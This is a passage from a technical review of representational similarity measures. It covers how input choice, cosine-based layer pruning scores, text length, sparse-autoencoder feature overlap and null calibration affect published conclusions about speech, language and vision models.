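Khaous and Wisniewski argue that the choice of inputs matters more than the choice of measure. Their main evidence is the gap between a pretrained speech model and a simple spectral representation in English. They repeatedly chose a random subset of the 28 English vowel categories and recomputed the gap. With five categories, the gap averaged 0.0545, but the gaps for two random subsets differed by 0.146 on average.

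| Categories compared | Average gap | Standard deviation between choices |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.055 | 0.144 |
| 7 | 0.054 | 0.082 |
| 12 | 0.059 | 0.047 |
| 20 | 0.058 | 0.023 |
| 28 | 0.059 | – |

The figure of 0.146 applies only to very small sets. Five categories have only ten distances between them, compared with 378 for 28 categories, so changing one category can change the correlation a lot. With 20 categories, the variation is less than half the gap, partly because any two sets of 20 must share at least 12 categories. Small sets do occur in practice, since Spanish, Mandarin and Polish have about five categories in this data.

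Khaous and Wisniewski compared different choices on one scale by expressing the average gap between pretrained models and spectral measurements as a percentage of the distance between an untrained network's score and a perfect one. The gap was 9.4% with RSA, 8.7% with CKA and 6.7% with Procrustes distance, so switching measures changed it by less than three points. When they varied the set of 14 English categories, the middle half of the results spanned 10.7 points. This supports their claim, but changing the distance used for the reference in RSA changed the gap by 7.2 points, and that distance is part of the measure. They say that only the choice of categories has an effect clearly different from those of the other choices. But the 95% interval for that effect, 9.5 to 12.1, covers only English and lies entirely within the interval for the choice of distance (−5.4 to 16.5).

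The choice of measure usually affected model rankings more. The table shows the rank correlation between the original ranking in English and the ranking after each change.

| Change | All 27 representations | 16 without untrained and other controls |
|---|---|---|
| Another set of 20 categories | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Another set of 14 categories | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Procrustes distance instead of RSA | 0.87 | 0.64 |
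| Another set of 5 categories | 0.54 | 0.31 |

Khaous and Wisniewski accept this, and say that the choice of categories changes rankings more than the choice of measure does only when there are few categories. A fair version of their claim is that the inputs strongly affect the size of a difference, while the measure affects which of several good models ranks first more than the inputs do. Analysts also have to choose categories only when each row of a representation combines many inputs. In most machine learning comparisons, each row is one input, and the analyst decides only which inputs to include.

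Rankings of languages were less stable. When the researchers changed the distance used for the reference, the rankings of the 27 representations before and after correlated at 0.93, but those of the 15 languages correlated at only 0.43 (95% interval −0.14 to 0.81). Excluding vowels shorter than 100 milliseconds also changed which languages showed the largest advantage for the pretrained model, with a correlation of 0.51. Khaous and Wisniewski conclude that their data support comparisons between models but not between languages.

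Reporting only the best layer can also bias comparisons. A deep model has many layers and a spectral representation has only one, so the deep model has more chances to score well. Khaous and Wisniewski estimate that this bias accounts for 46% of the reported advantage of pretrained models. The advantage did not hold in any of their 32 paired comparisons when they compared models at the same relative depth instead.

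## Published findings recomputed: layer importance, cross-language similarity and human categories

Replacing RSA with Procrustes distance changed which speech models ranked highest in Khaous and Wisniewski's comparison. Other researchers have checked published conclusions about language models in a similar way, keeping the model and the question but replacing cosine with another measure.

If a published finding doesn't hold when recomputed with a different similarity measure, the original result depended on the measure, provided nothing else changed. Recomputations also tend to change other things, such as the inputs, and those changes could explain the difference instead. Even if the measure is responsible, the new one isn't necessarily correct, because both can be wrong. A finding that holds under both measures could still reflect a weakness they share.

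### Scoring a layer by how little it changes its input

Developers who want a smaller model sometimes delete whole layers, and they need a cheap way to choose which ones. A common score compares a layer's input with its output, averaged over many tokens:

$$\text{score}(\ell) = 1-\cos(h_{\ell-1},\,h_\ell).$$

A layer with a score near 0 has barely changed the vector's direction, so it seems safe to delete. *On the Effect of Dropping Layers of Pre-trained Transformer Models* (2020) already used this cosine to choose layers to drop. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) used the corresponding angle, measured at the last token of each text. They deleted the run of layers across which the angle changed least, then repaired the model with a little fine-tuning. They could remove up to about half of Llama 2 70B's layers before its question-answering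 accuracy collapsed. They say in a footnote that they do not expect using another reasonable measure instead of angular distance to matter much.

Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, prove that the layer with the lowest cosine-based relevance score can be essential to a transformer's accuracy. For any set of distinct labelled inputs and any positive number $\varepsilon$, however small, there is a transformer whose lowest-scoring layer has a score of $\varepsilon$, and which labels every input correctly with that layer but gets every input wrong without it.

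In a three-layer example based on their proof, the network outputs "A" if the first coordinate of its final activation is larger than the second, and "B" otherwise.

| Layer | What it does | Activation afterwards | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (input) | | (0, 1, 0) | |
| 1 | Adds 100 to the third coordinate | (0, 1, 100) | 0.99 |
| 2 | Adds 1 to the first coordinate | (1, 1, 100) | 0.00005 |
| 3 | Multiplies the first coordinate by 101 and subtracts 100 from the third | (101, 1, 0) | 0.99 |

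The answer is A. Without layer 2, the first coordinate stays at 0, the final activation is (0, 1, 0) and the answer is B. The example depends on layer 3 amplifying layer 2's small change, and on the third coordinate dominating the vector's length without affecting the answer. That coordinate makes layer 2's change look tiny and the changes in the other two layers look huge. In trained models, rogue dimensions and massive activations can have a similar effect on the score.

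### Removing layers one at a time

Hinostroza and colleagues tested how close trained models come to this worst case by removing single layers from three 32-layer language models and measuring the change in accuracy on ten datasets. If the cosine score were a good guide, removing layers with higher scores would reduce accuracy more, giving a strong negative correlation between score and accuracy change. The correlation was −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo, so the score explained about 21%, 5% and 2% of the variance. These figures leave out the first two and last two layers, which are obviously important and would probably have made the score look better.

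The score also put layers in the wrong rank 93.8% of the time. Random ranks for 28 layers would be wrong 96.4% of the time, but requiring an exact match is strict when many layers have similar effects. Ignoring small errors, the score was wrong in 53.6% of cases.

Layer 16 of OLMo is the clearest case where the cosine score fails to reflect a layer's importance. The score is low, but removing the layer reduced accuracy by 66% on average, and to the level of guessing on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

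Some of the disagreement may come from differences in the inputs. Hinostroza and colleagues computed the cosine score on many examples joined into texts as long as the model could take, but ran each example separately to measure accuracy.

A more basic objection is that accuracy after removal also depends on how well the remaining layers process activations they never received in training, a mismatch Gromov and colleagues already describe. Deleting a layer sets its addition to the residual stream to zero. As with zeroed massive activations, accuracy may fall because the model loses a constant that later layers depend on, rather than information.

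Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two effects of replacing a component's output. The replacement deletes the information the output carried, but it can also "spoof" later components by giving them a misleading or impossible value. To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson replace the output with the constant that damages the model least. They tested attention heads and feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right continuation is "John". For the median component, the best constant caused 11.1% of the damage that zero caused and 33.0% of the damage that the average output caused, so most of the apparent importance under zeroing came from spoofing.

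Whole layers may behave differently from single components, but deletion alone can't show whether OLMo's layer 16 carries information or supplies a constant. Replacing what the layer adds with the best constant would help settle this. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that averages can also produce unfamiliar activations, so comparing several replacements is safer still. The paper's main pattern held across three ways of disabling small groups of neurons in Qwen2.5-32B.

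The objection matters less to someone who wants to delete layers and use what remains, because they care about the accuracy after deletion, whatever causes it to drop.

### Two conclusions about layers, recomputed

Hinostroza and colleagues then repeated two published analyses. The first, by He and colleagues (2024), had used cosine scores to conclude that the same layers are unimportant for almost every task. When measured by accuracy, however, a layer's importance depends on the task. Removing layer 14 of OLMo lowered accuracy by about 41% on a set of mathematics problems but by only 1% on programming instructions. Removing layer 23 of Mistral raised accuracy on the mathematics problems by about 25% and lowered it on programming by 6%.

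Accuracy is noisier than a cosine averaged over many tokens, so it would vary more between datasets even if layer importance did not. Hinostroza and colleagues found that the pattern of important layers largely settled after about 500 examples, which suggests that noise is not the whole explanation. The stability of the cosine score is also weak evidence for He's conclusion about whether tasks need the layers, because it shows only that layers rotate their inputs by similar amounts on different tasks.

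The second analysis, by Gromov and colleagues, compared knowledge and reasoning. They found that deleting the first few layers barely changed accuracy on MMLU but immediately reduced it on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, and on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a text. They inferred that deeper layers matter more for reasoning. Hinostroza and colleagues saw the same pattern in Llama 3 8B when they used cosine scores to choose which layers to delete. When they instead deleted the layers whose removal reduced accuracy least on each task, HellaSwag accuracy stayed above 75% with 22% of the layers gone, and GSM8K accuracy fell only slightly after two deletions.

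This recomputation changed the procedure as well as the measure. Gromov and colleagues deleted one block of consecutive layers, while the new method deletes a single layer, recalculates all the scores and repeats. Even with the cosine score, the new procedure made the drop on HellaSwag less abrupt. The result still shows that a model can do well on HellaSwag without some of its layers. It is weaker evidence about whether reasoning in general depends on depth.

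The next table shows which score is better for choosing layers to delete. It gives Llama 3 8B's average accuracy on eight benchmarks after 25% of its layers are deleted, without any repair. The full model averages 70.0%.

| Data used to choose the layers | Cosine score | Accuracy after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Each benchmark's own training set | 59.5% | 67.5% |
| A mixture of all eight training sets | 60.1% | 65.0% |
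| General web text | 59.7% | 50.2% |

Accuracy is a much better guide when the data resemble the eventual task, but a much worse one when they don't. It also takes 4.6 hours on average, compared with nine minutes for cosine.

Fine-tuning the reduced models on each task nearly erased the difference when 25% of the layers had been removed. On a scale from 0 for guessing to 100 for perfect answers, the models scored 60.5 when accuracy had guided the deletions and 59.6 when cosine similarity had. Even deleting layers at random gave competitive results. One would expect this if much of the original damage came from mismatched activations, but the fine-tuning also trained the models on the tasks. With half of the layers removed, the gap was larger, at 42.2 compared with 31.2.

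A layer's importance, as measured by accuracy after removal, also depends on which other layers are present. In Mistral, deleting eight layers at once based on their initial scores left an accuracy of 0.22 on the mathematics problems. Recalculating the scores after each deletion led to a different set of layers being removed and an accuracy of 0.44.

Other researchers have proposed replacements for cosine similarity that select different layers for removal. *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) scores layers by how errors propagate through them. This score correlated at 0.46 with the damage caused by removing single layers from Llama 2 7B, and removing the layers it selected harmed next-word prediction less than removing those selected by cosine. But the paper suggests that removing the layers selected by cosine better preserves performance on specific tasks.

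*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) skips a layer and measures how the computations of all later layers change. Nearly all layers affected the prediction at the current token, but the layers in the second half of the network depended very little on one another. A single importance score could not show these two findings separately. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) still uses residual cosine to compare models, though it acknowledges that its measures are simple and somewhat unstable.

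### Why longer texts look more alike

Cosine can also mislead when researchers compare whole texts. They usually turn each text into one vector by mean pooling, which averages the activations of all its tokens. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, show that the cosine between two such vectors depends on the lengths of the texts.

Suppose that every token's activation is a shared offset $\mu$ plus independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in each of $d$ coordinates.

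1. Averaging $n$ tokens leaves the offset intact and divides the variance of the noise by $n$. The average has an expected squared length of $\lVert\mu\rVert^2+\sigma^2d/n$.
2. For two unrelated texts with $m$ and $n$ tokens, the noise in one is independent of the noise in the other. The expected dot product of their averages is therefore just $\lVert\mu\rVert^2$.
3. Dividing the dot product by the two lengths, and writing $\rho=\sigma^2d/\lVert\mu\rVert^2$ for the size of the noise relative to the offset, gives

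$$\cos \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\rho/m}\,\sqrt{1+\rho/n}}.$$

The cosine rises toward 1 as either text gets longer, even though the texts share only the offset. Mitra and Kumar checked this with random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, an offset of length 10 and noise with a standard deviation of 1, which makes $\rho$ about 41. The formula then gives the following cosines.

| Tokens in the two texts | Expected cosine |
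|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.02 |
| 10 and 10 | 0.20 |
| 50 and 100 | 0.62 |
| 100 and 100 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 and 1,000 | 0.96 |

Strong anisotropy weakens the effect because it makes $\rho$, which is noise divided by offset, small. Mitra and Kumar therefore have the relationship backwards when they say that the effect grows in proportion to anisotropy. If random tokens have a cosine of 0.9, then $\rho$ is 0.11, and two texts of 100 tokens have an expected cosine of 0.999, which leaves the score almost no room to rise. With no offset, unrelated texts have an average cosine of 0 at every length. The rise is largest between these extremes, when the offset is modest and the noise is large. However, even a tiny rise can explain most of the variation in a set of scores if little else varies.

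The same mistake affects their account of the image and caption model CLIP. Caption length explained 21% of the variance in cosine similarity when they used the caption's final token, but less than 1% when they used mean pooling. They attribute the lower figure to low anisotropy and a small $\rho$, but low anisotropy would make $\rho$ large.

Real tokens are also less independent than the formula assumes. Neighbouring words share a topic, so averaging them cancels less of the variation.

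### Closeness to Python

Mitra and Kumar examined a claim that code models represent programs in other languages in a Python-like way, using 164 programming problems with solutions in Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. They measured "Python proximity", which is how much more similar a solution is to its Python version than to its versions in the other languages. In four code models, the ratio of the shortest to the longest token count explained between 52% and 75% of the variance in Python proximity. The depth of the programs' syntax trees and the share of tokens in common added at most one percentage point.

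This is strong evidence that length affects the scores, but it does not explain why Python would seem close to everything. Mitra and Kumar argue that the Python solutions have inflated cosines because they have the fewest tokens, but their own formula implies that a shorter text has a lower cosine with every other text. For example, if $\rho$ is 41, the Python solution has 50 tokens and the others have 100, the Java solution has an expected cosine of 0.62 with the Python one and 0.71 with the JavaScript one.

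Length alone would thus make Python look farther from Java than JavaScript is. This effect disappears as the lengths become equal, which fits the positive relationship that Mitra and Kumar found between length ratio and Python proximity. Differences in length can explain why Python proximity varies from problem to problem. If models do place Python near the other languages on average, the length effect would tend to hide that closeness.

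Mitra and Kumar then replaced cosine with linear CKA. In CodeLlama-7B, the variance explained by length and the other two factors fell from 72% to 13%, and the standardised coefficient for length went from +0.86 to −0.37. They interpret the sign change as Python going from a hub to an outlier. But the coefficient only describes how Python proximity changes with length. Whether Python is a hub depends on the average proximity, which can be positive or negative regardless of the coefficient's sign.

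### Is CKA a better choice?

The recomputation with CKA also used different tokens. Mean pooling averages over every token, but CKA requires matching rows, so Mitra and Kumar kept only the tokens that occur in both texts. In programs, many of these are likely to be brackets, operators and variable names. Cosine similarity compares the average activations of two whole texts, while CKA here measures how similarly the activations of their shared tokens are arranged relative to one another. The two measures could give different results even if text length affected neither.

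In a test on ordinary sentences with Mistral-7B, the length ratio between English sentences and their translations explained 23% of the variance in cosine similarity for French and 33% for German. It explained less than 1% of the variance in CKA. But CKA averaged 0.9997 for both language pairs, so it gave almost the same score to every sentence pair and left little variation for length or anything else to explain.

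Several things could push the score this high:

- **Few tokens in many dimensions.** For two unrelated sets of $n$ random vectors in $d$ dimensions, linear CKA is about $d/(d+n)$. That is 0.998 for ten shared tokens in Mistral's 4,096 dimensions. In Mitra and Kumar's simulation, where the shorter text has 100 tokens, it is about 0.98, although the vectors are pure noise.
- **A massive activation.** Mistral-7B has very large values at the start of a text. If the shared tokens include the marker that opens both texts, that one row can determine the whole score, as the dominant images did in Nguyen and colleagues' classifiers.
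- **Missing centring.** The formula that Mitra and Kumar print has no centring step. If their code also omits it, the shared offset alone would bring the score close to 1.

Their results for the RV coefficient, an older statistic, also suggest a difference in preprocessing. On centred data, it has the same formula as linear CKA. Yet length and the other two factors explained 30% of the variance in the RV coefficient, compared with 13% for linear CKA, and the coefficient for length was +0.51 rather than −0.37.

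Mitra and Kumar conclude from the high CKA scores that models represent different languages in similar ways, and that only the special status of English and Python was an artefact of the measure. The scores are poor evidence for the first conclusion, since unrelated noise can score almost as high. Testing the second requires a comparison in which length cannot favour any language. Some of the studies they criticise also decode intermediate activations into words, and the length effect does not affect that evidence.

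Subtracting the mean activation before pooling would be a smaller change than switching to CKA, and would give unrelated texts an expected cosine of about 0 at every length. The cosine between translations would still rise with length, because two texts with the same meaning also share a component specific to that meaning, and the formula applies to it just as it did to the offset. Comparing only texts with similar token counts avoids both problems. Mitra and Kumar recommend this too, along with reporting token counts and checking results with several measures.

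### Typical birds and sparse features

People consider some members of a category more typical than others. A robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, for example. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, asked whether language models organise categories the same way. They collected ratings of 1,049 items in 34 categories from 1970s psychology experiments and compared them with the embeddings of more than 40 models.

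The models reproduced the boundaries between categories fairly well. Shani and colleagues sorted the items into clusters and scored the match with human categories by adjusted mutual information, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match. The score averaged about 0.45 for input embeddings, which ignore context, and about 0.55 for each model's best layer. For typicality, they correlated the human ratings with the cosine similarity between each item and the name of its category, such as "robin" and "bird". The correlation was below 0.2 in most models, although it reached 0.38 in BERT. They concluded that language models compress categories efficiently but lose finer distinctions that people make.

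The weak correlation could be due to cosine rather than the models. Timkey and van Schijndel had found that standardising activations before computing cosine often brought similarity scores much closer to human ratings. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) replaced cosine altogether with a measure based on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary, and many of these features have a recognisable meaning. Bolik and colleagues listed the features active for each word and measured the Jaccard overlap between the lists.

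Shani's conclusion still held when feature overlap replaced cosine as the similarity measure. In models ranging from GPT-2 to the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, feature overlap had almost no correlation with human typicality. Feature overlap was usually somewhat worse than cosine at recovering category boundaries. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the best layer scored 0.43 with cosine and 0.30 with feature overlap. In the larger Gemma models, feature overlap computed from some autoencoders did slightly better than cosine.

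Bolik and colleagues found that cosine similarity and a measure based on autoencoder features ranked the members of a category similarly when applied to the same layer. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the autoencoder computes its features from the same activation that the cosine uses. Neither measure would detect typicality if the model encoded it in a few directions with little variance, as Lampinen and colleagues' networks did with their hard feature.

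The clustering results are less stable than the typicality results. Bolik and colleagues report scores between 0.06 and 0.12 for input embeddings and describe them as consistent with Shani and colleagues' scores, but those averaged about 0.45. The two studies share only some of their models. They also cluster differently: Shani and colleagues used k-means, which normally relies on Euclidean distance, while Bolik and colleagues used k-medoids with cosine distance. Running both methods on the same embeddings would show how much of the gap comes from the method. The claim that input embeddings already contain human categories may depend on the measure used.

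Feature overlap can also understate similarity. Bolik and colleagues added adjectives to a noun, turning "shovel" into "yellow shovel", and checked which of the noun's features remained active at the noun. They expected the features to persist, since a yellow shovel is still a shovel. Between 20% and 60% of them disappeared, depending on the layer and the number of adjectives. In deeper layers, a single adjective removed about half, so the overlap between "shovel" and "yellow shovel" could not exceed about 0.5.

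Part of this instability comes from counting each feature as either on or off. In Gemma 3 270M, about 80% of the lost features that had been active in earlier layers were close to zero at the noun, and few were strongly suppressed. A small change in activation can therefore remove a feature from the list. The loss may also reflect a real change in the representation, since it could be useful for a model to represent a shovel differently when its colour is given. When Bolik and colleagues combined two parts in artificial data with known features, sufficiently wide autoencoders mostly kept the features of both, so the method does not always lose features in this way.

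Neither study shows whether language models can judge typicality, because both measure how close a word is to the name of its category. A model could use typicality in its answers without encoding it as closeness to that name. Researchers could test this directly by asking the models to rate the same items, or by comparing the probabilities they give to "robin" and "penguin" as examples of a typical bird.

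## Published findings recomputed: do large models converge on one representation?

Similarity scores have also supported a much broader claim about nearly all large networks. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued that networks trained for different purposes, on different data and even on different kinds of input are converging on one representation, a statistical model of the reality behind their training data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things; photographs and sentences correspond to the shadows.

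### The evidence for convergence

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places, using mKNN with ten neighbours. Models that solved more of 19 standard vision tasks had representations more similar to one another than weaker models did.

Comparing a vision model with a language model requires paired inputs. The researchers took 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, gave the images to the vision models and the captions to the language models, and checked whether images with similar activations had captions with similar activations. For each pair of models, they reported the highest score over all pairs of layers. They also capped the largest 5% of activation values, because transformer activations have extreme outliers. The better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models. Language models that matched the vision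 model DINOv2 more closely also did better on HellaSwag and GSM8K.

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. Few representations suit many tasks at once, larger models are more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions. They also prove a result for an idealised world in which images and words each record every event without losing information. Some training methods push the dot product of two activations toward

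$$\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)},$$

plus a constant, where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that $a$ and $b$ occur close together. Images and words would record the same events, so these probabilities would be the same for both, and so would the dot products. Real captions leave out most of what an image shows, and the researchers accept that the proof does not cover this case.

The highest score between a language model and a vision model was 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this score reflects strong alignment plus noise or weak alignment with major differences still to explain.

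### Scores that unrelated representations would get

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, objected that similarity scores can rise with model size even if the models have nothing in common. One cause is width, the number of units in a layer. For linear CKA, the argument goes as follows:

1. Take two unrelated representations of $n$ inputs, with $p$ and $q$ uncorrelated units of equal variance. The true covariance between a unit of one and a unit of the other is zero, but a finite sample never gives exactly zero. With variances of 1, the squared covariance averages $1/(n-1)$.
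2. The numerator of linear CKA adds up these squares for all $pq$ pairs of units. Squares can't cancel, so the total averages $pq/(n-1)$.
3. The denominator also grows with width, but more slowly as long as the layers are narrow compared with $n$. The score therefore rises with width.

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for the chance score, which simplifies to

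$$\text{CKA}_{\text{chance}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{p}{p+n+1}\cdot\frac{q}{q+n+1}}.$$

When two layers have the same width $d$, and $d$ is much smaller than $n$, this is about $d/n$, the baseline that Gröger and colleagues derive. The approximation fails for wide layers. With 1,024 inputs and a width of 4,096, $d/n$ is 4, but CKA cannot exceed 1. The full formula gives 4,096/5,121, or 0.80.

The same problem affects the comparison across model sizes. If a vision model has 768 units per layer, its chance CKA score with a language model rises from 0.46 to 0.59 as the language model's width grows from 1,024 to 4,096. Larger language models are usually wider, so raw CKA could rise with model size even if the representations became no more similar.

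These figures assume that variance is spread evenly over all directions, which is rarely true of trained networks. For roughly normal activations with uneven variance, the participation ratio replaces the width in the formula. Two layers with a participation ratio of 25 would have a chance score of only 0.02, however many units they had. The figure of 0.80 is therefore close to a worst case, and the actual baseline has to come from the activations. Gröger and colleagues measured this baseline for pairs of vision transformers on the same 1,024 images and found that it did grow with the models' combined width (correlation 0.88).

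Width also inflates the score of representations that really are similar. If the true CKA, with unlimited data, is 0.25, the measured score with 1,024 inputs, 4,096 units per layer and evenly spread variance would be about 0.85, only slightly above the 0.80 for unrelated layers.

Nearest-neighbour overlap has a much lower baseline. If two representations are unrelated, each of an input's ten neighbours in one has a chance of 10 in 1,023 of also being among the ten in the other. Expected mKNN is therefore

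$$\frac{k}{n-1} = \frac{10}{1023} \approx 0.0098,$$

assuming independent inputs and no tied distances. Width does not appear in the formula.

Deeper models can also score higher by chance when researchers report only the best pair of layers, because there are more pairs to choose from. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, while models with 32 and 24 layers have 768. If the chance scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest of 144 would average about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 768 about 3.2. Correlation between neighbouring layers weakens this effect. Gröger and colleagues prove an upper limit on it that does not assume independence and grows with $\sqrt{\log M}$ for $M$ pairs.

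This effect is small for mKNN. If we treat the inputs as independent, a chance score has a standard deviation of about 0.001, so searching 768 pairs would raise the expected chance score only from 0.010 to 0.013. Huh and colleagues report 0.16, which is far higher.

### Null calibration and bias-corrected CKA

Gröger and colleagues estimate the chance score by shuffling the inputs of one model, so that each image is compared with a random caption. Their procedure, null calibration, works with any similarity measure:

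1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest, $T$.
2. Shuffle the rows of one model's representations, using the same shuffle for all its layers. Recompute every score and again keep the highest.
3. Repeat step 2 between 200 and 500 times.
4. Sort the shuffled results together with $T$ and take the value 95% of the way up as the threshold $\tau$. With 200 shuffles, it is the 191st of the 201 values.
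5. Report $\max\left(\frac{T-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$ for a measure whose maximum is 1.

The result is 0 if the real pairing does no better than the threshold, and 1 if the representations match perfectly. In the example with a true CKA of 0.25, the measured CKA is 0.85 and the threshold is about 0.80, so the result is $0.05/0.20 = 0.25$. An mKNN of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.013 becomes 0.15, so calibration barely changes it.

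The shuffled data must go through the same search over layers as the real data, because in simulations, calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the highest result still gave deeper models higher scores.

Researchers already had a quicker remedy for CKA's width problem, called bias-corrected CKA. It removes the diagonal entries of the two kernel matrices, which compare each input with itself. Every input resembles itself in every representation, so these entries match however the inputs are paired, and they can dominate the score in wide layers with few inputs. Removing them and adjusting the centring brings the expected score for unrelated representations to about zero, although individual scores can be slightly negative.

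Murphy and colleagues compared two convolutional networks with brain scans and magnetic recordings of people looking at the same images. Ordinary CKA hardly changed when they shuffled the brain responses, so most of the score did not depend on which image a person had seen. Bias-corrected CKA was zero for shuffled responses and slightly positive for brain scans paired with the correct images. It also reproduced an established pattern, in which early visual areas match early network layers best. For the magnetic recordings, it showed no similarity even with the correct pairing.

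In simulations by Gröger and colleagues, calibrated CKA and bias-corrected CKA gave nearly the same results. The bias correction needs one calculation instead of hundreds, but it works only for CKA and does not account for the effect of choosing the best pair of layers.

### The trend after calibration

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with 12 language models and 17 vision models, for a total of 204 pairs. The table gives the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to the vision models.

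| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| RBF CKA | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Bias-corrected CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN, 10 neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| mKNN, 100 neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Calibration weakened the trend for measures that use all distances or dot products, but not for nearest-neighbour overlap. The researchers found the same difference when they compared language models with video models.

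The Procrustes figures come from only 48 pairs, all involving DINOv2, because the distance takes a lot of computation to calculate. On those pairs, the RV coefficient, which equals linear CKA on centred data, fell from 0.92 to 0.31. Procrustes distance lost slightly less of its trend than CKA did on the same models.

Bias-corrected CKA averages about zero for unrelated representations, so the width baseline cannot explain its correlation of 0.65. Calibration must have removed the remaining correlation by correcting for the search over layers and for random variation in the scores.

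A correlation of 0.45 is still some evidence of a trend, but weaker evidence than 204 pairs suggest, because the pairs share 12 language models. All 204 pairs scored significantly above chance on both kinds of measure, but the increase in similarity with capability mostly disappeared.

This weakens the original argument less than it might seem, because Huh and colleagues had not relied on CKA. They reported that it showed only a very weak trend, even among models of the same kind. A correlation of 0.86 is compatible with a weak trend because it measures how consistently the score rises, not by how much. They had also already defended their choice of measure, arguing that CKA counts every pair of inputs, although the exact similarity of an orange to Bill Gates may not matter. When they restricted CKA to shared neighbours, the trend became clearer as they included fewer neighbours.

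Calibration partly supports this defence by showing that the trend in mKNN is not a product of width or depth. It can't address the concern that "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" settled on mKNN after CKA had shown little convergence. Gröger and colleagues describe their conclusion as refining the hypothesis rather than refuting it. In their version, which they name after Aristotle, networks converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them.

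### Do neighbours agree while distances do not?

That study's evidence about distances is weak. Gröger and colleagues used RBF CKA with a very small bandwidth, so that only the closest inputs counted. Raw scores were near 1, but calibration removed nearly all the similarity. With a kernel this narrow, as in Davari and colleagues' experiment with two cubes, both kernel matrices probably contain little except each input's similarity to itself. They would then match under any pairing, so the test could not detect agreement about distances. With larger bandwidths, the similarity was significant, but its growth with capability flattened.

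*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) reports a more direct test. It notes that mKNN and CKA differ in two ways. mKNN is local and considers only which inputs are related, while CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. Either difference could explain why only one measure kept its trend.

To separate the two, You and colleagues built a global measure that ignores distances. For each representation, they joined all 1,024 inputs in a minimum spanning tree, the set of 1,023 links with the smallest total length that connects every point. The score is the share of links that two representations' trees have in common. After calibration, all 204 pairs of models scored above chance, and the score generally rose with model size, as mKNN did. The two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968. From this they conclude that convergence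 extends beyond local neighbourhoods.

The tree also captures local structure, because it always contains the link from each point to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of it. Some of its correlation with mKNN therefore follows from how the tree is constructed. The researchers acknowledge that the tree captures only one form of global structure.

Their test of distances is more convincing because it keeps the related pairs fixed. They divide all distances in a representation by its 90th percentile, then weight each shared neighbour or link by

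$$w = \exp\!\left(-\frac{|\log D_X-\log D_Y|}{t}\right),$$

where $D_X$ and $D_Y$ are the two rescaled distances and $t$ sets the tolerance. The table shows how much of the original calibrated score remained on average.

| Tolerance $t$ | Weight if distances differ by 10% | mKNN remaining | Tree overlap remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

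Any mismatch between distances lowers the score as the tolerance shrinks, so the drop alone does not show that distances fail to converge. The percentages are roughly what we would expect if a shared pair's two distances differed by 15 to 20% on average. Whether that counts as disagreement depends on how much distances vary within each representation.

The change in the trend is better evidence. Similarity increased less with model size as You and colleagues required closer agreement about distances, for both neighbours and tree links. Local and global scores differed clearly only at the strictest tolerance, 0.0001, where 89.7% of model pairs still had significant neighbour scores and 40.2% had significant tree scores. The results for video and text were similar. So the pattern depends more on whether a measure compares which inputs are related or how far apart they are than on whether it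 is local or global.

### What shuffling cannot remove

Shuffling destroys the pairing of inputs but preserves each representation's geometry. It can therefore rule out chance, including similarity due to width, sample size or the search over layers. Any agreement that depends on the correct pairing remains, whatever its source.

One such source is similarity inherited from the inputs, which even untrained networks show. Shuffling breaks this similarity along with learned similarity, so the calibrated score still includes it. Gröger and colleagues found a calibrated CKA of zero for unrelated random networks that received the same Gaussian noise. But that result cannot hold for all inputs, because wide random linear maps roughly preserve the distances between inputs that vary in only a few dimensions. Removing inherited similarity takes a separate step, such as Cui and colleagues' correction.

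Calibration also doesn't remove the effect of a dominant input. Suppose one of 1,024 images has an enormous activation in both representations. CKA is close to 1 with the correct pairing, but in 1,023 out of 1,024 shuffles the two large activations are no longer paired and the score is low. The calibrated score therefore stays close to 1, even if the two representations of the other 1,023 images are unrelated.

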